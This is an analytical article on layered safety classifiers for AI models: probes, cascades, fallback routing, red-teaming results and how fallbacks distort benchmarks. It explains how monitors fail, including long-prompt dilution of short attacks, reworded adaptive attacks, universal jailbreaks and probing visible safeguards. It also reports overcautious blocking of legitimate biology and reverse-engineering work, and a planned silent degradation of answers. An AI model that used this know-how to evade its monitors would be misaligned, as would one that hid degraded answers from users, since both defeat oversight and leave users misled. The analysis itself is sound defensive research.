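| 99% | 99% | 98.01% | 199 |

The second number in the product has to be measured on escalated cases. A classifier with 99% recall on all harmful exchanges would miss 100 of the 10,000 if it ran alone. If the first stage also misses all of those 100, the cascade catches 9,500. If it misses none of them, the cascade catches 9,400. When both stages have to flag an exchange before the system acts, the cascade catches slightly more harmful exchanges if the stages miss the same ones.

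### A probe in front of a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues reached their final design for Anthropic's models in stages. The previous generation had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. They missed some harmful exchanges in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get around but took 50% more compute to run.

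They then put a smaller language model in front of a newer exchange classifier. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the classifier and escalated about a tenth of the traffic to it. Because the smaller model ran on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's total compute, so the obvious next step was a first stage that used less.

In the final design, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe reads the model's activations and updates its score as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. The system then combines the two scores:

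$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a logit, the raw score before conversion into a probability. Higher values mean harm is more likely. The combined score depends on both the probe and the classifier, so if the probe's logit is 2, the classifier's has to fall below about −2.4 to make the combined score negative.

The probe runs throughout the answer, so an exchange that starts below the threshold can still cross it later. If it never does, the classifier never runs on it, and the recall limit applies. Cunningham and colleagues aimed to set the first-stage threshold in the earlier two-stage version so that it flagged the "vast majority" of their red-teaming examples. That still leaves some that the second stage could not catch.

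### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A classifier that monitors an answer as it appears has to judge it before the text is complete, but the training labels record only whether the whole exchange was harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary probe training to deal with this.

One is smoothing. During training, they average the probe's logits over the last 16 tokens:

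$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 12 and the fifteen before it score −2 each, the average is about −1.1, so a single odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. In use, the system replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number. Windows longer or shorter than 16 tokens made the probe worse.

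The other change is a weighted loss. Consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on text that is perfectly innocent. The new loss gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

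$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \cdot \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label for the whole exchange, BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual error for a yes-or-no prediction, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. If three positions have smoothed logits of −3, 0 and 4, their weights are about 0.1%, 1.8% and 98.1%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, any confident alarm gets nearly all the weight and a large penalty. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

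Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best. When the probe used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 as input, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with the Haiku-based classifier. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which is one reason to follow it with a second check.

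### Why different classifiers combine well

On the same test set, averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier beat averaging two external classifiers, even though the pair of external classifiers took more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the exchanges correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other, and they infer that the probe picks up different signals. All three were trained on the same kind of data, but the external classifiers process the text from scratch, while the probe reads the internal state of the model writing the answer.

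A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two scores each equal the right value plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 (1 + \rho)}{2}$$

Two similar classifiers make mostly the same mistakes, so the second adds little. Averaging two classifiers' scores removes only 5% of the variance when their correlation is 0.9, compared with 35% when it is 0.3.

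The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which makes all the combinations look slightly better than they are. The effect is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku-based classifier, since equal weights did almost as well.

Averaging reverses the earlier conclusion about shared mistakes. When both stages must flag an exchange, an attack that only one of them flags is missed, but when the system averages their scores, a high score from one can make up for a low score from the other. In the production cascade, this can happen only after the probe escalates the exchange, so the classifier can't help with the attacks that the probe scores lowest, where an independent score would be most useful.

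### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each of the four systems, offering up to $35,000. The testers had eight dangerous questions and looked for one method that would get a system to answer all of them. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a method that got answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

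| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

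The extra computation fell sharply, to about 1% in the final system, according to Anthropic. Not all of the reduction came from cascading. Even without a first stage, the two-stage system's newer exchange classifier would have cut the extra computation to a third, because it used an updated model and more efficient software.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they are not, and Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The results are good evidence that the final system isn't much less robust, but weaker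 evidence that it is more robust.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no method got useful answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found such a method against the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful answers through however good the classifiers were.

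To measure the burden on ordinary users, Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, which cleared more than 99% of them. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

### Consulting a language model only when the probe is unsure

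Google DeepMind's cascade treats high scores differently. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their rule has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

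One design passes prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores without a second check. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model with instructions for classifying them. Anthropic's system instead runs a second check on every exchange with a high score.

Kramár and colleagues compared detectors by a weighted average of their error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04% on this measure, and the selected probe had 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, since the probe was sometimes right where Flash was wrong. The margins of error overlap widely, so the saving in cost is better established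 than the gain in accuracy.

### Long prompts hide short attacks

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. But a prompt to Gemini can contain whole code repositories and run to a million tokens. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so they looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
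|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens, which dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that score +10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, which clearly indicates an attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack. An attention probe uses a weighted average, with learned weights that favour relevant tokens, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant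 tokens can still outweigh a few relevant ones.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes maximums instead:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \big( v_h \cdot y_j \big)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after a small network has processed it, and each of the $H$ heads has its own learned direction $v_h$. Each head contributes only its highest-scoring token, so adding harmless text cannot lower the score.

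Adding harmless text can raise it, though. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough by chance to cause an alarm, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Something like this may explain why the version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that the researchers selected takes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. This keeps short attacks detectable while reducing the effect of isolated high scores, much as smoothing does in Anthropic's probe. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly, building on the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced designs that also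 rely on maximums.

Better designs did not solve deliberate evasion. On a set of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

### Confident mistakes

The two-threshold rule works well if the probe's mistakes have scores near the middle. For harmful prompts, the recall of the whole system is

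$$r = P(s \ge \tau_2) + P(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2) \cdot r_{\mathrm{LM}} \;\le\; 1 - P(s \le \tau_1)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language model's recall on the prompts it receives. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful prompts, 700 score above the upper threshold, 250 fall between the two and 50 score below the lower one. A language model that catches 90% of the middle group brings the total to 925. A perfect one brings it to 950, because it never receives the other 50.

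Those 50 are confident errors, and distribution shift can make them much more common. The diluted attack in the earlier example scored −0.999, far from the uncertain middle and close to the −1 that harmless text scored. Widening the middle enough to include the attack would send almost all ordinary traffic to the language model. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data without long prompts, so with an averaging probe, their threshold search would not have revealed the problem.

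An attacker benefits in the same way if the probe's score falls below the lower threshold, because the language model then doesn't check the request, so the attacker only has to deceive the probe. Making the request look ambiguous to the probe doesn't help, because the language model will then check it.

This rule also leaves confident false alarms uncorrected, because a harmless prompt that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack without the language model checking it. A probe that scores long prompts too high would therefore cause false alarms even if the language model were excellent. Anthropic's single threshold avoids this problem, but it is just as vulnerable to attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

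### Filtering by topic or by signs of an attack

OpenAI gave its first stage an easier task than Anthropic's, which has to recognise attempts to get harmful information. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model works out where the content falls in a list of biological threats and whether the user may see it.

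A topical filter can escalate a dangerous question about a virus simply because it is about biology, without having to judge intent, which attackers often disguise. The drawback is that it also sends every student's homework on cells to the second stage. A filter that looks for attacks can escalate far fewer requests, but it may miss an attack that looks innocent. A disguise can also get past a topical filter if it changes what the request appears to be about. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two approaches on the same traffic.

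OpenAI measured a recall of 96.0% for its topical classifier and 83.8% for its reasoning monitor. Multiplying these figures would not give the recall of the whole system, because they come from different test sets. The first covers biology conversations in general, while the second comes from a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The classifier's misses still limit the whole system in practice. If it missed dangerous biology conversations at the same rate as other biology conversations, no improvement to the monitor could raise the system's recall above 96%.

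OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a first stage in which any of several classifiers can send content to the second stage. For the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added topical classifiers that read the model's activations and kept an updated version of the older classifiers. Two classifiers that each caught 96% of the content they should flag would together catch 99.84% if their misses were independent, but still only 96% if they missed the same content.

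This time OpenAI also reported recall for the whole cascade, on a difficult set of real and synthetic examples.

| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If prompt and answer checks made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 98.7% of the biology cases and 94.9% of the cybersecurity cases. The actual combined figure for cybersecurity is less than one percentage point above the figure for answer checks alone. If all three figures describe the same conversations, correlated errors meant that checking the prompt as well added almost nothing in cybersecurity.

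Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers that look for signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company built on these safeguards for a later model, Astra, and that Astra's protections may interrupt legitimate work, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

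The UK AI Security Institute tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each round, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the testers reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

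## Sending flagged requests to a different model

With a fallback, a flagged request goes to a second model that is less capable in the dangerous subject or handles it more carefully. After a false activation, the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. A fallback protects less than a refusal does, because an attacker still gets whatever the second model will provide. In the formula for overall harm, $h_1$ is now the harm that people can do with the fallback model, so a correct switch prevents only the difference in harm between the two models.

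### ChatGPT's router for sensitive topics

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It chose a model separately for each message, so one routing error need not affect the rest of the chat. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

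The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that users weren't told of a switch unless they asked. OpenAI had first presented this routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but a user called Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model too, as did questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness. Requests that might involve something illegal seemed to go to another model. Critics found the switching patronising and said it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Lex's tests show that false activations happened, but not how often in ordinary use.

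OpenAI was also improving the model that the router switched away from. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of August 15 with the version that replaced it on October 3. The share of answers without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% in conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its models had handled badly, so the models would score higher on ordinary conversations.

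A better default model makes a missed activation less harmful. If a router had missed a fifth of the conversations in the first test and left them to the default model, those conversations would have produced about 15 unsafe answers per 100 conversations in the test with the August model, and about 1.5 with the October model.

### Rerouting suspected cyberattacks

OpenAI used a fallback for a different purpose with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with the same two-stage design as OpenAI's biology monitor. Its reasoning model looks for cybersecurity content that is harmful or "high-risk dual use". Attackers and defenders both do dual-use work, such as scanning many systems for weaknesses. OpenAI sends some of the flagged traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

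On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers. But only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in the risky categories. OpenAI accepted this low precision in order to catch more. The test consisted largely of borderline cases and past failures, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic.

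Attackers could still get past the reasoning model. In 1,375 hours, OpenAI's testers found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all six test prompts. A second group of testers confirmed 132 cases in which the reasoning model should have blocked something and didn't. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

Users first noticed the opposite error. The Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) began with a user whose sessions suddenly became slower and felt different on February 12. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. In another discussion, posted by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users wrongly and that the company appeared to have fixed it.

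OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation on the rerouting that its monitors might flag work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number of users. At that point, only an early test version of the command-line tool notified users when their requests were switched to another model, and OpenAI promised to add the same notice to its other products within days. The notices would link to a page where users could verify their identity and regain access, according to an OpenAI message quoted in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on the company's forum.

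A very small portion of traffic can still mean a noticeable number of people, because OpenAI at first applied many of its checks to whole accounts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and an account loses the stronger model after three flags in a week. A developer who makes 1,000 requests a week can expect one false flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of three or more is

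$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 8\%$$

For someone who makes 50 requests a week, the chance is about one in 50,000. The threshold is hypothetical, but any rule that counts flags this way will mostly affect the heaviest users. False flags also tend to cluster, because a developer whose project triggers one today will probably be working on the same project tomorrow.

OpenAI said it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests. This limits the damage from each error but gives up information about an account's pattern of activity. According to the system card, the most serious cyberattacks are long campaigns, which are easier to recognise from that pattern than from one request.

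When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can limit access for a single end user if the company sends an identifier for each user. Without identifiers, the whole company can lose access because of one person's suspicious requests.

Complaints continued after the first weeks. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collected reports from April of flags on a routine user-interface redesign and a machine-learning competition entry. Vaughan advises developers to tell the model that their work is defensive, which may well help, although an attacker can make the same claim.

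### What Fable 5's classifiers cover

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable's classifiers run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A harmless question about a software project can therefore trigger a fallback to a different model because of something in a file the user didn't write.

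For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network after a break-in | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
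| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though some accidental blocks will occur |

The prohibited category contains some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software. Anthropic includes them because they help attackers much more than they help defenders.

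Anthropic wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, since defenders need to fix them, but not ones that only Fable or a top expert could find. This rule is awkward for a classifier to apply because a request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether the program contains an obvious mistake or a subtle one. The difference may become clear only after the model has found the flaw. The boundary also moves whenever another developer releases a better model.

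The blocked part of the low-risk category overlaps with the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Besides catching ambiguous requests, the margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, all the harmful ones score above 60, and the system switches models at 30. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points will let some requests in the margin through, but a harmful request that would have scored 65 still scores 45, so the system still switches models. Nothing harmful gets through unless a jailbreak lowers its score by more than 30 points. If the system switched at 60, even a small reduction could let a harmful request through.

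This protection also sends every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60 to a different model. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier models. A larger margin is easier to accept when there is a fallback, because most of the people affected still get an answer.

### The June bypass and the August biology update

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the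 next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is selector recall for one known attack method and gives little information about unreported ones. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the bypass itself did little damage. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a comparison with the fallback model is the right test. If Opus 4.8 would have given the attacker the same help, sending the request there would have prevented nothing. By that standard, the classifier burdened ordinary programmers while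 adding very little security for these particular requests.

The same reasoning appears in a draft scale that Anthropic proposed for grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the grade is 0 regardless of the other factors. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. It would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

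When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost every biology question. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter for Understanding AI describes asking it "What is protein?" and being switched to a weaker model. Anthropic says it chose such a broad classifier so that it could release the model for other subjects while it worked on a more precise classifier. Waiting would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

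The August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and let Fable answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. The 85% figure covers both justified and unjustified fallbacks, so a classifier that had only become less sensitive could produce the same drop. Anthropic reported a check on dangerous material but gave no figures for recall before and after the update.

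### Where each request goes

At launch, Fable's fallback was Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since added destinations and given some Opus models fallbacks of their own. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes these fallbacks. The table shows what happens when a classifier flags a request. The Fable column also covers the later versions 5.1 and 5.2.

| Request | Sent to Fable 5 | Sent to Opus 5.5 | Sent to Opus 5 |
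|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use biology | Goes to Opus 5 | Goes to Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Certain work on building frontier AI models | Goes to Opus 5 | Goes to Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 | Goes to Opus 4.8 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A model can be a safe destination for flagged requests on one subject but not another. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology projects that could lead to serious harm, so flagged biology requests can go to Opus 5. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own fallback, and a request to write an exploit must go to Opus 4.8.

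Anthropic blocks prompts that try to make a model reveal its private reasoning, rather than sending them to a different model. A competitor could use that reasoning to train another model. Anthropic doesn't explain why it blocks these prompts instead of rerouting them, but a weaker model's reasoning may also be worth copying, and all the models in the table block such prompts. Users can still ask a model to explain why it did something.

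When flagged requests can go to several destinations, the classifiers can send a request to the wrong one as well as fail to flag it. If they mistake a biology question for a cybersecurity one, the user gets an older model than necessary. If they mistake an exploit request for a biology question, it goes to Opus 5, whose own cyber classifiers may catch it and pass it on. A harmless request misclassified as an attempt to extract reasoning gets no answer from any model.

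In Anthropic's apps, a switch lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. The original request is still in the conversation after the user changes back and may set off the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. A false activation in Fable can therefore affect many more answers than one in ChatGPT, which routes each message separately. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation and they decide what to do.

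### Showing or hiding the switch

Fable 5 now displays a notice when it switches models and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. Anthropic originally planned to hide its safeguard for one category of requests. According to Understanding AI, the system card published at launch said that Fable would subtly degrade its answers to requests that seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", without any sign to users. This safeguard worsened Fable's own answers instead of switching to another model.

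Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash began within hours, although the paragraph was buried in a 319-page document. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Late the next evening, Anthropic announced that it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead and tell users when it did.

The case for hiding a safeguard is that a visible one helps attackers test it. A notice tells them at once whether their latest wording got past the classifier, so they can try hundreds of variations and keep the ones that work. Without a notice, they have to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, which takes time and expertise. If attackers can't easily find out what the classifier flags, the developer may need a smaller safety margin and so flag fewer legitimate requests.

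How well hiding the safeguard works depends on the task. Someone who asks for faster code can measure its speed, and comparing many answers would eventually reveal a pattern. A hidden safeguard slows such a person down, but it probably can't stay hidden from a well-funded competitor, the kind of user Anthropic seemed to be worried about.

Ordinary users have much less chance of noticing. Models make mistakes anyway, so someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a classifier caused it. That person may build on the bad answer and won't know to switch models, rephrase the request or report an error. Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". The developer also loses information, since Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its classifiers and users can't report false activations they don't know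 about.

The Codex user had to search through logs to find GPT-5.2's name, which most people wouldn't have done.

Anthropic also discourages people from probing a visible safeguard by charging for some blocked requests. The user pays if a biology, AI-development or reasoning-extraction classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output. Anthropic says that this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage, presumably because many more of them are legitimate. The charges add up for someone who tries thousands of variations, but a user with one wrongly flagged question also has to pay.

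### Testing a model that sometimes hands over

Critics of the hidden safeguard also worried that it would prevent academic researchers from benchmarking Fable. Visible fallbacks cause a milder version of the same problem, because a test of the product no longer measures a single model.

The effect of flagging a request depends on how the tester connects to the model. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers flagged questions by default. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns an ordinary success code with a note that the model stopped, and a testing script that ignores the note could record the response as a wrong answer.

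In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the classifiers flag 100. Fable answers the other 900 and gets 810 right. Opus answers the flagged 100 and gets 60 right, whereas Fable would have got 80 of them right.

| How the tester treats flagged questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts them as wrong | 81% |
| Uses the answers from Opus | 87% |
| Leaves them out | 90% |
| Tests the underlying model without classifiers | 89% |

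All four are legitimate measurements, but of different things. The second describes what an app user would experience. The fourth describes the model's ability, which matters for judging how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the classifiers. Leaving out the flagged questions gives the highest score here because those questions were harder than the rest.

When the safeguard is visible, a tester can at least report the number of fallbacks next to the score. The hidden safeguard would have left the tester with one score and no way to tell which questions it had affected.

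The problem is worst in the subjects the classifiers cover. At launch, a biology test run through the app would mostly have measured Opus. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI reported that Anthropic's new models led several rankings of general ability and coding, and listed safety classifiers as a feature of Fable 5 only. A score for Mythos 5 in biology or hacking would therefore be a poor guide to what Fable's users get, even though both use the same underlying model.

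Results also go out of date when Anthropic changes a classifier. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, then got a normal answer within days. The August update reached Anthropic's own apps before it reached Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so for a time different models could answer the same question depending on where someone asked it.

### Sessions, requests and fallbacks

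Published rates for these systems measure different things. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports, citing early data from Anthropic, that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. A session can contain one request or hundreds. OpenAI gives no number for its "very small portion of traffic", and Anthropic's 85% is a relative reduction in one kind of fallback. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a share of exchanges, so comparing it with the 5% doesn't show that Fable's classifiers fired a hundred times as often.

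To see how much the unit matters, suppose 5% of sessions contain one fallback. The fallback is equally likely to happen at any point, and the user then stays on Opus until the session ends.

| Requests per session | Sessions with a fallback | Requests that trigger one | Requests that Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

In long sessions, very few requests trigger a fallback, but Opus answers many more because the session stays on Opus after the switch. A developer could quote the third column to make the system look unobtrusive, but the fourth is closer to what users experience.

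Fallback rates also differ widely between users. Someone who writes marketing copy may never see a fallback, whereas Anthropic tells people who do cybersecurity work to expect a lot of them. The 5% average dates from June, before the new cyber classifier increased false activations and the biology update reduced them. The update's 85% cut applies only to biology fallbacks, so its effect on the total depends on their share. If biology accounted for 40% of all fallbacks, the total would fall by 34%.

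### When the words are not enough

A selector that reads only the text of a request will be wrong about some requests however good it is, because it has to treat identical requests identically. A security tester with a signed contract and a criminal may both ask for code that exploits a certain flaw, in the same words. Legitimate biology can also resemble dangerous work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers deliberately make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research of this kind.

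*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io, 2026) describes people who, in autumn 2026, were using AI agents to study the software in their own devices. Some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been examining Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming. The consequence was milder in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a flagged request runs again on Opus 4.8 and the session stays on that model.

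Neither company bans reverse engineering, and Anthropic lists studying malware among Fable's benign uses. But searching a compiled program for flaws can trigger a cyber fallback, and it begins with the same steps as studying malware. Some affected researchers are moving to models they can run on their own computers, where no company's classifier checks what they do.

Verified access gives the selector information that isn't in the text. Let $q$ be the share of people sending a particular request who are attackers, $H$ the harm from helping one of them, and $F$ the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Blocking the request is the better choice when

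$$q \cdot H > (1 - q) \cdot F$$

If helping an attacker is 100 times as bad as turning away a defender, the system should block a request once the probability $q$ that it comes from an attacker exceeds about 1%. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them are attackers. Then $q$ is 2%, so the system should block all 1,000 requests, which turns away 980 defenders.

Now suppose 90% of the defenders verify their identity, and so does one attacker. Only about 0.1% of the verified group are attackers, so the system should help them. Among the 117 people who haven't verified, 16% are attackers, so the system should keep blocking them. The system now turns away 98 defenders instead of 980, but it helps one attacker. If helping an attacker is as bad as turning away 100 defenders, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 980 defenders turned away to 198. The gain depends heavily on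 how well the programme keeps attackers out. If nine of them got through, more than 1% of verified users would be attackers, and the system should block the group again.

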